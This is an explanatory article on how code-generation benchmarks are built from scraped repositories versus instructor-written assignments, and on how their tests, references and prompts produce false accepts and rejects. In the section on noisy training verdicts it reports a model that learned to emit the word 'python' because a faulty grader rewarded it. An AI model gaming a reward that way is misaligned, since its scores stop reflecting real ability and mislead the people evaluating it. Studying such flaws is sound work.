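# Code-generation test sets: scraped repositories versus curated, instructor-written assignments

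## What a code-generation test item is and how its label can be wrong

A code-generation benchmark is a set of programming tasks for measuring how well a language model writes code. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and produces text, including code, in response to requests. The model attempts each task, an automatic procedure checks the result, and the model's score is the share of tasks it solved. Developers use these scores to compare models, so it matters whether the procedure checks results correctly.

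Benchmark builders have two main sources of tasks. They can harvest requests, solutions and tests from public code, which programmers wrote for their own purposes, or they can use tasks that people, mainly programming teachers, wrote in order to grade the answers. Harvesting takes little effort and yields large sets. Teachers' assignments are scarcer but should be cleaner. How far cleaner tasks make up for a smaller set depends on what can go wrong inside a single task.

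### The parts of an item

An *item* is one task in a test set. It consists of a prompt (the request, usually in plain English), a *reference solution* (the answer stored with the task) and a *grader* (the procedure that judges a model's code). It often also includes context, which is surrounding code ranging from a function heading to a whole repository. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 such items. Each has a function heading, a short description of what the function should do, a reference solution and tests (an average of 7.7 per item).

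A smaller, invented item will serve for the rest of this section. Its prompt is "Write a function `largest_even` that takes a list of integers and returns the largest even number in it." Its reference solution is:

```python
def largest_even(nums):
    return max(n for n in nums if n % 2 == 0)
```

The expression `n % 2` gives the remainder after division by 2, so the function keeps the even numbers and returns the biggest. For the list `[3, 8, 5, 2]` it returns 8.

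The *label* of an item is whatever the benchmark treats as correct, which for code depends on the grader. If the grader compares text, the label is the reference solution. If the grader runs tests, the label is the pass or fail verdict, and the reference solution mostly confirms that a program can pass the tests. A grader makes a *false accept* when it passes code that does not do what the prompt asks, and a *false reject* when it fails code that does.

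### Grading by comparing text

The strictest comparison is *exact match*. *SkCoder* (2023) defines it as the percentage of generated programs with the same token sequence as the reference, a token being a unit such as a name, a number or a bracket. Here is a program that exact match rejects:

```python
def largest_even(values):
    return sorted(x for x in values if x % 2 == 0)[-1]
```

This code sorts the even numbers and takes the last one, which is the largest. It differs from the reference only in a few names and in sorting instead of using `max`. Writing the reference more carefully would not help, because even a task this small has dozens of correct answers and the reference is just one of them.

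BLEU is a more lenient comparison. *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) describes it as a score for machine translation. It measures the share of the candidate's single tokens that also occur in the reference, and does the same for runs of two, three and four tokens, counting no token or run more often than the reference contains it. The score is the geometric mean of these four shares, reduced if the candidate is shorter than the reference. On Chinese-to-English translations, BLEU's correlations with human ratings were 0.96 and 0.99.

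Small errors matter more in code than in prose, because one token can reverse what a program does. Changing the final `0` in the reference to `1` makes the function return the largest *odd* number. The table compares that wrong program with the correct sorting program, using only the `return` line of each.

| Runs shared with the reference | Odd-number program (wrong) | Sorting program (correct) |
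|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 14 of 15 | 10 of 19 |
| Pairs | 12 of 14 | 4 of 18 |
| Triples | 11 of 13 | 3 of 17 |
| Runs of four | 10 of 12 | 2 of 16 |
| BLEU | 0.87 | 0.23 |

The example is contrived, but the problem also occurs in real output. Chen and colleagues computed BLEU for programs that their model Codex wrote for HumanEval, and found that the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily. Text scores are now used mainly as a supplement to test results. For example, *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (2026) reports both and treats test results as the primary measure.

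### Grading by running tests

A grader that executes tests runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with expected ones. For the invented item, the tests might be:

```python
assert largest_even([3, 8, 5, 2]) == 8
assert largest_even([7, 10]) == 10
```

The sorting program now passes, as it should. The *pass rate* is the share of items on which a model's program passes every test, and *pass@1* is the expected pass rate when the model gets one attempt per item. Because a single attempt is a noisy measurement, Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 programs per item, counted the number c that passed, and estimated the more general pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes:

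$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{items}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the probability that k programs drawn from the n include none of the passing ones. For k = 1 the bracket reduces to c/n, so an item on which 50 of 200 programs pass contributes 0.25.

Running tests removes the dependence on wording, but the verdict is now only as good as the tests. Both tests above use positive numbers, and so they accept this program:

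```python
def largest_even(nums):
    best = 0
    for n in nums:
        if n % 2 == 0 and n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

Given `[-4, -3, -2]`, it returns 0, which is not in the list. A *weak test* checks too little of the requested behaviour and so causes false accepts. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives a real case from HumanEval, where the task was to return the sorted common elements of two lists. ChatGPT's program sorted them and then converted the result to a set, a data type that does not preserve order, yet it passed every original test. Extra tests can catch any particular mistake, but a Stanford position paper, *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests*, argues that no finite number of them can separate correct code from code that only looks plausible.

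Tests can also demand too much. Suppose the item's author had written:

```python
assert largest_even(nums=[3, 8, 5, 2]) == 8
```

Python lets a caller pass an input by name, and the reference passes this test. The sorting program crashes because its input is named `values`, and nothing in the prompt specifies that name. This is an *over-strict test*, which causes false rejects by requiring a detail that the prompt neither states nor implies.

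Some real tests also check for things the problem description doesn't mention. In one item from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from bug reports and fixes on GitHub, the tests import a function called `get_annotation` that the description doesn't name. Many valid solutions therefore fail before the tests check any behaviour, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). In another item, the original fix dealt with three separate bugs and the tests cover all three, but the prompt describes only one.

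People will disagree in borderline cases about what a prompt "implies". Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, propose settling these cases by imagining competent developers who know the repository and have read the prompt, but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix. The tests are fair if every reasonable correct fix these developers might write would pass. They consider it fair to test for a standard type of error that a careful reader would infer, but not for the exact wording of an error message.

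The prompt does not cover lists with no even number, such as `[3, 5]`. On that list, the reference stops with Python's `ValueError`, the sorting program stops with an `IndexError`, the loop program returns 0, and a cautious programmer might return `None`. None of these is a mistake, so a grader that includes `[3, 5]` with any one expected result will reject reasonable programs, though someone could argue that Python convention implies the `ValueError`. The item has an *underspecified prompt*, meaning that the prompt leaves out something the grader requires. The author can repair it by dropping the test or by adding "the list contains at least one even number". One HumanEval prompt avoids a similar problem by beginning "Given a non-empty list of integers", and Liu and colleagues added explicit input conditions to 83 of the 164 items to keep their additional tests within the defined range.

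Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, give a compact way to see how these defects relate. Write B(T) for the behaviour the tests check, B(P) for the behaviour the prompt requires, and B(G) for everything the reference solution does. In a well-formed item

$$B(T) \subseteq B(P) \subseteq B(G).$$

The reference does everything the prompt requires, plus some incidental things, such as raising `ValueError` on `[3, 5]`. Weak tests leave much of B(P) outside B(T). Over-strict tests check incidental behavior of the reference that the prompt doesn't require, so B(T) is no longer contained in B(P). Over-strict tests are easy to miss because the reference passes them, so an author who checks the tests by running the reference sees nothing wrong.

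A label can also be wrong because the reference solution has a bug. Liu and colleagues found 18 defective reference solutions in HumanEval, about 11% of the items. The one for a date-checking task lacked a pair of brackets, so it classed 12-31-1999 as an invalid date, and none of the original tests exposed the error. Anyone who uses such a reference to compute new expected outputs copies its bug into the tests.

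Some labels become wrong after release. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reported on repairs to 28 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. Of those tasks, 43% had broken or were at risk of breaking because they relied on package versions, online services or web pages that change.

False accepts are easier to demonstrate than false rejects. Aggarwal and Hu point out that one wrong program that passes is enough to show that a test is weak, whereas a program that fails may simply be wrong. Someone has to check the failing program against an informally worded prompt before concluding that the test is at fault, so counts of false rejects depend more on judgement.

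### Noise in training data and noise in a test set

Builders of training data accept wrong labels that would be unacceptable in a test, with good reason. *Distant supervision* means training on labels taken from an existing resource instead of from people who annotate each example. Mintz, Bills and colleagues (2009), in *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data*, used the term for a system that learned to extract facts from text. They took pairs of names that a public database listed as related, such as a film and its director, and treated any sentence containing both names as possible evidence of that relation. Many sentences were misleading, since "Steven Spielberg's film", for example, might mean that he wrote or produced it. But the system combined clues from many sentences, which made them informative even when each was inconclusive alone.

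The same method works for code. In *JuICe*, Agashe, Iyer and Zettlemoyer (2019) trained on programmers' public notebooks, treating the text above each piece of code as a request for that code. Increasing these noisy examples from 100,000 to 1.5 million raised exact match on a cleaner test set from 1.33% to 5.71%.

A model can learn even from a grader that is often wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of models that train on automatic verdicts. In one study, researchers flipped the verdicts for 40% of the training questions, and the model still scored 72.02% on a mathematics test, against 75.85% with clean verdicts. Random errors largely cancel out, while the correct signal accumulates. But a different model collapsed when 30% of the verdicts were flipped, and errors that follow a pattern are far more dangerous. When a grader wrongly rewarded answers that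 contained the word "python", accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% because the model learned to produce the word.

A test set has no later stage at which errors can cancel. Suppose a model's programs are truly correct on a fraction p of items, and the grader wrongly accepts a fraction a of incorrect programs and wrongly rejects a fraction b of correct ones. Then the expected score is

$$a(1-p) + (1-b)p = a + (1-a-b)\,p,$$

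which is the formula that Gupta and Joshi give for a noisy reward. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 73%, one that is right 80% of the time scores 66%, and a perfect model scores 80%. Adding more items of the same quality makes the 73% more precise without moving it any closer to 90%.

The formula also understates the problem because it assumes that errors affect all programs equally. The test that passes its input as `nums` fails every program that uses another name, so two equally capable models with different naming conventions would get different scores. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten popular test sets, and warned that such errors may lead people to pick the wrong model.

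### Four kinds of test set

The builders of a *scraped set* collected prompts, solutions and tests automatically from public code or forums. In a *curated set*, people wrote, selected or checked the items so that each can be graded fairly. Curated sets include *instructor-written sets* and *purpose-written sets*. In an instructor-written set, teachers wrote the prompts, and often the tests, for graded coursework. In a purpose-written set, the builders wrote every item from scratch for the benchmark.

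HumanEval is purpose-written because the model it was built to evaluate had trained on a large part of GitHub, where solutions to existing programming problems were already plentiful. Writing the problems from scratch did not prevent faulty references, as the date-checking item shows, and it does not guarantee a complete prompt either. In DeepSWE, a recent purpose-written set, Yao and colleagues found a task that involves writing output to named files. Its prompt does not make clear what should happen when a file name contains a colon. The reference handles that case, but many models' programs do not.

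A test set can also be both scraped and curated, since "scraped" describes how builders obtained the items and "curated" describes the care that went into them. Instructors wrote the test items in JuICe, but the builders found the assignments by searching GitHub, where copies with solutions had ended up, and filtered them largely by automatic rules. For SWE-bench Verified, builders first scraped bug reports and fixes, and software engineers then reviewed 1,699 of the resulting items and kept 500. In both cases the answers were already public when the benchmark appeared, which HumanEval's builders had tried to avoid by writing their own problems.

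## How test sets are built from public repositories and forums

Programmers write comments above their functions, ask questions on forums and report bugs, and these texts appear near code that roughly corresponds to them. Builders of scraped test sets use a script to pair the text with the code, so nobody has to write a task. Around 2018, they paired each text with the code beside it and graded models by comparing their output with that code as text. Since 2023, the best-known scraped sets have come from changes to existing code, because a change often comes with tests.

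### Pairing text with nearby code

Java programmers usually describe a method (a function that belongs to a class) in a comment directly above it. Iyer, Konstas and colleagues (2018), in *Mapping Language to Code in Programmatic Context*, used those comments as prompts. They collected Java files from about 33,000 GitHub repositories and took the code under each comment as the reference solution. They also supplied the names and types of the class's variables and the headings of its other methods as context. Their dataset, CONCODE, has 100,000 training examples, 2,000 examples for tuning and 2,000 test items.

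They kept each repository in one part of the split, so that a model could not benefit from having trained on the same project. They also dropped any test item whose comment appeared word for word in the training data. Otherwise the test items come from the same scraped material as the training examples. Agashe and colleagues, who built the notebook dataset JuICe a year later, said this was because having people curate the test items would have been prohibitively expensive.

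Some of these items lack context that the answer depends on. Iyer and colleagues left out every class that inherits from a parent class, because its methods may use code in another file, but other dependencies remained. One prompt is "Clear the update-timestamps data". Their model wrote `region.clear()`, while the reference is `region.evictAll()`. The context gives the type of `region` but not that type's methods, so a model could not determine from it that `evictAll` exists. The cleaning scripts also removed information by replacing all quoted text in the code with a placeholder, on the grounds that it is often a debugging message. In an item about loading a library from code.jquery.com, the reference assembles a web address from several pieces, two of which are now placeholders.

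Exact-match scoring rejected some good answers. For "Empty the violations list", the model emptied the existing list, while the reference created a new one. Iyer and colleagues thought the model's version was better, but it counted as a failure. Of the 100 outputs they read, 11 matched the reference and 2 more did the same thing with different code. Exact match therefore missed 2 of 13 correct programs, though that is far too few to estimate a rate.

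Forum answers are harder to pair with prompts because their code serves several purposes. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, an answer about removing duplicates from a list may contain an import line, a sample list, the actual solution and printed output. *Learning to Mine Aligned Code and Natural Language Pairs from Stack Overflow* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2018) treated each question title as a prompt and every unbroken run of lines in the answers as a candidate solution. A three-line block gives six candidates: three single lines, two pairs and the whole block. According to the researchers' hand labels, only about one in 10 Python candidates and one in 17 Java candidates fitted the question. The usual shortcut, taking the whole code block from an accepted answer that contained just one, was right only 50 to 60% of the time.

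Their alternative was a classifier that estimated the probability that a candidate answers the question. Some of its inputs were simple facts, such as whether the candidate was a whole block, contained an import line or came from the accepted answer. The rest were scores from a translation model, trained on about 34,000 unchecked Python pairs, for how likely the code was given the question and vice versa. These scores were unreliable for import lines. For example, `import datetime` doesn't answer "How to get current time in Python?", even though the two look closely related.

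People did a small share of the work. One of the researchers labelled 418 Python and 200 Java questions and found 254 usable "how-to" questions among them. According to the project's own description, *CoNaLa*, professional programmers later annotated the classifier's top-ranked pairs, and the team retrained the classifier on those annotations. The released dataset contains 598,237 mined pairs and 2,879 curated ones, 500 of which form the test set.

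Crowd workers also rewrote the question titles for the curated part, because a title rarely contains everything in the answer. On the page that Carnegie Mellon University maintains for the dataset, "copying one file's contents to another in python" becomes "copy the content of file 'file.txt' to file 'file2.txt'". Without the rewrite, no model could have reproduced the file names in the reference. The same page reports that a simple baseline model had a BLEU score, on a scale of 0 to 100, of 10.58 after training on the curated pairs alone and 14.26 after the organisers added 100,000 mined pairs. The mined pairs were therefore useful for training, but the organisers did not include them in the test set.

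Husain, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *CodeSearchNet Challenge*, went back to comments on a much larger scale, pairing about 2 million functions in six programming languages with their documentation. They built the pairs for code search, which means finding an existing function that fits a query, but the pairs have the same form as code-generation items. They used scripts to remove very short functions, very short descriptions and near-duplicates, and split the rest 80-10-10 into training, validation and test data. They also cut each description to its first paragraph to make it look more like a search query. This removed detailed discussion of inputs and return values, which hardly matters for search, but someone writing the function would need it.

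Husain and colleagues called the result "quite noisy" because, for example, some comments describe an older version of the code. Expert labels for a dataset of this size were "economically infeasible", so they collected expert labels only for a second, much smaller test. It had 99 queries, mostly from Bing, and volunteers with programming experience made 4,026 judgements of how well a function fitted a query. Volunteers who rated the same pair agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

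The two tests ranked the models differently, so anyone who relied on the scraped one would have chosen the wrong model for searching. A self-attention network, the kind of design that modern language models use, did best on the roughly 200,000 scraped test pairs, but a far simpler model that ignores word order did best on the expert-labelled queries. Husain and colleagues attribute the difference to vocabulary, because programmers tend to write documentation alongside the code and in the same terms, while people who search use their own words.

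In all three datasets, the main evidence that a text describes a piece of code is that the two appear together. The text often does describe the code, but it may be about something else. Agashe and colleagues examined a sample of their scraped notebooks and found that most of the noise came from text that referred to a different code cell, such as the one above it.

### Mining code changes

The history of a software project offers a better grader. Suppose a public project contains the faulty loop version of `largest_even`, the one that returns 0 for a list of negative numbers. A user opens an *issue*, which is a public bug report or request, saying that `largest_even([-4, -3, -2])` returns 0. A developer responds with a *pull request*, a proposed change to the project, which repairs the function and adds a test:

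```python
assert largest_even([-4, -3, -2]) == -2
```

Once the maintainers merge the pull request, all the parts of an item exist. The issue is the prompt, the project just before the change is the context, and the repaired code is the reference solution, usually called the *gold patch* in this setting. The new test is a *fail-to-pass test* because it fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code. It shows whether a model has fixed the bug. The project's older tests, such as one that expects 8 from `[3, 8, 5, 2]`, pass before and after the change. These *regression tests* (or pass-to-pass tests) show whether the model has broken anything else.

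In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) automated this procedure for 12 popular Python projects. They downloaded 93,139 pull requests and kept the merged ones that changed at least one test file and resolved an issue. A script identified the issues by searching for phrases like "fixes #24". These filters left 11,407 candidates.

When a pull request resolves several issues, its tests may cover more than the prompt does. In the earlier example, sympy-18199, the tests cover three bugs but the prompt describes only one. The task comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, and involves a function that finds every x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a given number when divided by p. The prompt reports that the function misses the solution x = 0. The original pull request also extended the function to values of p that are not prime. OpenAI found that models often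 fix the described bug correctly but fail the tests for the other two issues. Jimenez and colleagues say their script joins the texts of all the issues that a pull request resolves. This pull request lists all three, so it is unclear why two are missing from the prompt.

The next step was to split each candidate's changes by file path. Changes to files with a word like "test" in their path became the grader, and all other changes became the gold patch. This rule is crude because many tests depend on a *fixture*, such as a sample input file, and a fixture stored outside the test folders would end up in the gold patch. The model never receives the gold patch, so a correct program would fail because the file is missing.

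The prompt consists of the issue and any comments posted before the developer's first commit (a saved change in the project's history). Jimenez and colleagues left out later comments because they might reveal the solution. But people often settle the details of a fix while working on it, so the prompt also lacks anything they agreed on after that commit. About a third of the items from Matplotlib, a plotting library, have an image in the issue text, which a text-only model receives only as a link.

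Even a correctly sorted test may be too strict, because the developer wrote it for one particular solution. In the item pylint-4551, the issue asks for a diagram-drawing tool to show the types that programmers declare in their code. The developer solved it by adding a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't name but the test file imports.

Jimenez and colleagues had anticipated this fault. They meant to discard every item whose tests, run on the old code, produced an `ImportError` or an `AttributeError`, the two errors that Python typically raises when a name doesn't exist. They reasoned that even a human developer could not guess such arbitrary names. A solution to pylint-4551 without `get_annotation` produces that `ImportError`, so the filter should have caught the item. The filter missed it, as did the engineers who later selected SWE-bench Verified, even though three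 experts had reviewed each problem.

Finally, the builders had to run each candidate's tests. Old code needs old versions of Python and other packages, and setting up a separate environment for each item would have taken a great deal of manual work, so they built one environment per release of each project, based on the latest item from that release. They then ran the tests with and without the gold patch, and discarded the candidate if the installation failed or if no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 items, a fifth of the candidates and about 2.5% of the original pull requests. However, OpenAI reported that some tests could still fail on correct code, depending on the operating system or Python version.

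Under these rules an item needs only one fail-to-pass test, and 60% of the items have exactly one. One test can make several checks, so the count doesn't prove that the tests are weak. But the median item also has 51 regression tests, so a typical SWE-bench item is tested much more heavily for damage to old behaviour than for the requested change.

### Writing the missing text: SWE-Bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da et al., 2025) uses the same basic method but with larger code changes from more projects. People also added missing information to the prompts.

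| | SWE-bench | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 2,294 | 1,865 |
| Repositories | 12 | 41 |
| Languages | Python | Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Go |
| Where an item comes from | a merged pull request that resolves an issue | two consecutive commits |
| Average gold patch | 33 lines in 1.7 files | 107 lines in 4.1 files |
| Most items from one repository | 850 (Django) | 100 (a fixed limit) |
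| Prompt | issue text | rewritten issue, requirements, sometimes an interface |

Of the 1,865 items, 731 are public, 858 are private, and 276 come from the private code of startups, partly to keep solutions out of training data. The builders excluded small edits, so every gold patch changes at least 10 lines.

Starting from commits removed the need for a linked issue, but often left very little text to work with. One commit had only the message "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)". A person wrote a full bug report from it, with steps to reproduce the problem and the expected behaviour.

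The new "requirements" text lists behaviour that the tests check and that a model might not infer. One task is to add Google Books as another data source for Open Library, an online book catalogue. Its requirements state that the program must log a warning and skip the book if Google Books returns more than one result. If a test checks the exact wording of an error message, the requirements include that wording. The "interface" text gives the names, locations and inputs of any new functions that the tests call. A line naming `get_annotation` would have made pylint-4551 fair.

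Jimenez and colleagues tried to remove items whose tests required more than the prompt specified. Deng and colleagues mostly added to the prompts until they covered what the tests required, although reviewers also removed individual tests that were irrelevant or too broad. Engineers built the environments by hand, and the team ran the gold patch's tests several times to find and remove *flaky* tests, which pass on one run and fail on the next without any change to the code.

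With the extra text, GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public items and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7%. With the problem statement alone, they solved 8.4% and 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to false rejects, since models without guidance write a wider variety of solutions and the tests accept only a few of them. False rejects probably explain much of the drop, but the requirements also specify what to build and sometimes which file to put it in, which makes the task easier. The experiment can't separate the two effects. Either way, the low scores fit poorly with the builders' statement that a model should be able to solve each task from the problem statement alone.

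Adding text to the prompt does not fix a test that checks too little. The main request in one SWE-Bench Pro item, taken from the forum software NodeBB, is to let people register with an invitation token and no email address. Both tests supply an email address, so neither checks the request. The developers had only adjusted existing tests to fit a function's new inputs. A script that looks for changed test files cannot distinguish such an adjustment from a real test of the new feature.

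The tests can also be wrong. One item comes from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, and involves an operator called "is not one of". Given the number 3 and the list 5, 3.14159, 4, the operator should return true, because 3 is not in the list. The developers had mistakenly made the operator behave like its opposite, "is one of", and their test expected false. They later corrected this, but the benchmark has the earlier version, so a model can pass only by departing from the prompt and repeating the developers' mistake. Running the gold patch could not have exposed the problem, because the patch and the test contain the same error.

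### Why the parts do not fit together

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. It withdrew the recommendation that July, after an audit led it to estimate that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* attributes the faults to how the source material was produced. People wrote the issues and pull requests to collaborate, often over long exchanges between contributors and maintainers, so the description, merged code and tests do not always form one self-contained task. The tests tend to be too strict because developers write them to confirm one specific change, without needing to allow for other solutions.

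The four cases fit this explanation well. Importing `get_annotation` caused no trouble in the original project because the function existed by the time anyone ran the test. The SymPy developer had no reason to split the tests by issue, since a single pull request fixed all three issues. Flipt's developers could correct their operator whenever somebody noticed the mistake. Reviewers and users of a working project catch such problems over time, but a benchmark uses a single snapshot of the project as the right answer.

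If a benchmark prompt is open to several readings, the grader has to accept all the reasonable ones, and tests that a developer wrote for a single solution rarely do. Deng and colleagues note that real engineering tasks can also be underspecified, and that their items without the requirements are potentially interesting for that reason. But an engineer who receives a vague request can ask what it means, and the person who made it can look at the result and accept an unexpected solution. Benchmarks usually allow neither.

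### What scraping buys

Scraped sets have remained popular because they offer realistic tasks that are very hard to get any other way. The average SWE-bench item comes from a codebase of 438,000 lines, which no one would write just for a test question. Models have to find the few lines that matter, understand code written by many people and avoid breaking it, which is much closer to a programmer's job than filling in a single function.

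Public repositories contain a large and varied supply of test items. SWE-bench covers a web framework, an astronomy library and ten other projects, and other researchers have since applied its method to languages such as Java, Rust and C++. Jimenez and colleagues produced 19,000 training examples from 37 more projects with almost the same scripts by dropping the condition that a pull request must include tests. Because developers keep fixing bugs, researchers can also collect items newer than a model's training data.

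The amount of human work involved is harder to estimate. Jimenez and colleagues wrote that their process needs "minimal human intervention", which is true of the collecting, but they set up the environments by hand. For SWE-Bench Pro, people also wrote the requirements and reviewed the tests. Scraping still gave them the codebase and the solution, and saved them most of the work on the tests. But people now wrote the prompts by hand, whereas CONCODE's prompts had taken almost no work.

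## How test sets are built from graded programming assignments

Students have to be able to work out from a programming assignment what their code should do without seeing the answer, and teachers have to be able to check whether it does, sometimes for hundreds of submissions. A benchmark item has to meet almost the same requirements. Benchmark builders still have to find the assignments, separate the prompts from the answers and obtain trustworthy solutions. Software that labels the parts of an assignment has automated much of this work.

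### How nbgrader marks up an assignment

A Jupyter notebook is a document made up of cells. Some contain text and others contain code, with the output of each code cell below it. Data scientists use notebooks for exploratory work, and many teachers use them for homework. nbgrader is a free tool for creating and grading such homework. An assignment on the `largest_even` task might begin with a text cell containing the prompt, followed by two code cells:

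```python
# Answer cell
def largest_even(nums):
    ### BEGIN SOLUTION
    return max(n for n in nums if n % 2 == 0)
    ### END SOLUTION
```

```python
# Test cell
assert largest_even([3, 8, 5, 2]) == 8
### BEGIN HIDDEN TESTS
assert largest_even([-4, -3, -2]) == -2
### END HIDDEN TESTS
```

This is the teacher's version. The *Highlights* page of nbgrader's documentation explains the next steps with a similar example. nbgrader generates a student version that replaces the solution with a placeholder and omits the hidden test. The student writes an answer and can run the visible test. After the student submits the notebook, nbgrader restores the original test cell, runs the whole notebook and checks for errors.

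The function heading stays in the student version because it is outside the solution markers. This supplied code, called *boilerplate*, prevents the fault in pylint-4551, where the tests needed a function that the issue never named. Here the test calls `largest_even`, a name the student can see.

nbgrader records the role of each cell in *metadata*, which is information that the notebook file stores but does not normally display. Among the entries in nbgrader's *JSON Metadata Format* are an ID for the cell, the number of points it is worth, and two true-or-false values, `grade` and `solution`. Together these two values give the grading mode:

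| Cell | `grade` | `solution` | Carries points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer that tests will grade | false | true | no |
| Tests | true | false | yes |
| Answer that a person will grade | true | true | yes |

nbgrader's *Creating and grading assignments* explains that the points for an automatically graded answer are assigned to its tests. Other metadata entries lock the test cells and help nbgrader detect whether a student has edited them. Agashe and colleagues say the metadata also covers the boilerplate and whether a cell contains an instructor's solution or a student's submission, but nbgrader's current documentation lists no separate entries for these.

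The metadata in an nbgrader notebook is very useful for turning notebooks into test items, because it records which cell the teacher marked as the answer and which cells grade it. CONCODE had to assume instead that a comment describes the code below it.

### From homework to test items

Many students post their homework on GitHub after handing it in. To build the test items in JuICe, Agashe and colleagues searched GitHub for notebooks with nbgrader metadata and collected 13,905 of them, each with several problems. Many students had posted answers to the same assignments, so the researchers grouped the submissions by problem ID and point value, which gave them an average of 8.9 submissions per prompt.

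They then chose one correct solution per problem, picking at random if there were several. A submission counted as correct if the information saved in the notebook indicated that it had passed all the tests without an error. They also moved any boilerplate from the answer cell into the context above it, so that a model would not have to guess the function heading. This produced 1,510 items.

In these items, a teacher wrote the prompt but a student wrote the reference solution. The teacher's tests are the main evidence that the solution is correct, and they are incomplete. If an assignment had hidden tests, the student's copy would lack them, so running it without errors would check only the visible ones. In the `largest_even` assignment, the loop program that returns 0 for a list of negative numbers would pass those visible tests. Some tasks are hard to test. One JuICe item provides data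 on terrorist attacks and asks for a line plot of the number of attacks per year, and code can run without an error and still draw the wrong line.

The second route used in-class exercises. For these, teachers often use ordinary notebooks without nbgrader metadata and publish the solutions in a second notebook. Agashe and colleagues looked for notebooks with "solution" in the title and paired each with another notebook from the same repository if the other title lacked that word and more than half of the cells were the same, which gave 170,000 pairs. Where corresponding code cells differed, they assumed the solution notebook had the teacher's answer and the other had the student's. They kept the teacher's answer only if the same notebook and solution also appeared in at least two other repositories, which left 2,215 items.

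Finding several copies of a notebook is good evidence that it came from a course, since classmates often upload the same material, but weak evidence that the answer is correct, because students also copy the teacher's mistakes. This route used no tests and supplied 59% of the curated items, so the accuracy of those labels depends on how careful the teacher was. The rule also guaranteed that every one of these solutions was already public in at least three places.

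The two methods produced 3,725 items in total, which the researchers split at random into 1,744 for development and 1,981 for testing. Selecting the items mostly by automatic rules reduced the manual work, but the set is still tiny compared with the training data, which they scraped from 659,000 public notebooks of all kinds.

| | Scraped training examples | Curated development and test items |
|---|---|---|
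| Number | 1,518,049 | 3,725 |
| Link between prompt and code | the text cell directly above the code | nbgrader's labels or a matching solution notebook |
| Evidence for the solution | none beyond valid Python syntax | recorded test results, or a teacher's solution with copies in two other repositories |
| Average prompt | 39.6 tokens | 57.2 tokens |
| Average solution | 38.8 tokens | 33.7 tokens |
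| Code that uses variables or functions from earlier cells without the prompt naming them | 48.2% | 61.9% |

The curated prompts are longer even though the solutions are slightly shorter. Teachers add details that programmers would have little reason to include in notes for colleagues. In a sample of 50 prompts, 27% named variables or functions to use, 9% gave example inputs and outputs, and 7% contained equations. One assignment is to write a function that swaps the first two characters of one string with those of another, then joins the strings. Its prompt includes an example in which "mix" and "pod" become "pox mid". Agashe and colleagues judged 96% of a sample of curated items solvable from the text and context, compared with 68% of the training examples.

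A prompt can become incomplete when a test-set builder extracts it from its notebook, because it may depend on earlier cells that a student could scroll up to read. About 11% of the sampled prompts referred to something much further up, such as a text-processing object "we created in part 2". The best model in the study received only the three cells before the answer, and 10% of the errors the researchers examined involved problems that needed more context than that.

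### Clear prompts with a crude grader

Teachers had written tests for many of these problems, but JuICe graded models by comparing the text of their code with a reference solution, using BLEU and exact match. The reference was often one student's solution, picked at random from several correct ones, so the same output could pass or fail depending on which solution was picked.

Agashe and colleagues used students' own solutions to estimate human performance on part of the test set. The students scored about 60 BLEU and 23% exact match. If their solutions were correct, exact match rejected about three quarters of them. Some mismatches came only from variable names, and the researchers expected a much higher score after standardising them.

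The errors of their best model lead to a similar estimate. The model scored 5.57% exact match on the development set, but in a sample of 50 failures, 15% of the programs did the same thing as the reference in different code. Applying that share to all the failures adds about 14 percentage points and puts the model's true accuracy near 20%, though with such a small sample it could be anywhere from about 13% to 31%. At the central estimate, exact match accepted only 28% of the model's correct programs, close to the 23% for students, even though the teachers' prompts were clear.

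The obvious remedy was to run the teachers' tests, which Agashe and colleagues suggested as future work. But their data cleaning made this difficult, because they had replaced the quoted text in the solutions with placeholders, as in CONCODE. A model trained on such code cannot learn to write working file names or column names, and many data science programs crash without them.

### Running the teachers' tests

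In *Training and Evaluating a Jupyter Notebook Data Science Assistant*, Chandel, Clement and colleagues (2022) built a test set called Data Science Problems from nbgrader assignments and the instructors' `assert` statements. They started with about 33,000 nbgrader notebooks from 448 GitHub repositories in JuICe's development data and tried to run each one in a standard installation of Python 3.9. They discarded any notebook that had a cell running for more than ten minutes, was missing a data file, or needed a library outside the usual data science collection. This left 2,134 notebooks.

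A notebook can run without testing the answers in it, so the researchers kept a problem only if the test cell after the answer had an `assert` that mentioned a function, class or variable the answer defined. The final set has 1,119 problems from 306 notebooks, less than 1% of the notebooks they started with.

Coursework can be hard to run even when a teacher prepared it. About 6% of the notebooks passed the execution step, compared with a fifth of SWE-bench's candidates at the corresponding step. The comparison favors SWE-bench because its builders set up environments by hand, while Chandel and colleagues used a single standard installation. But it still suggests that much of the work of making a runnable test set is the same whoever wrote the prompts.

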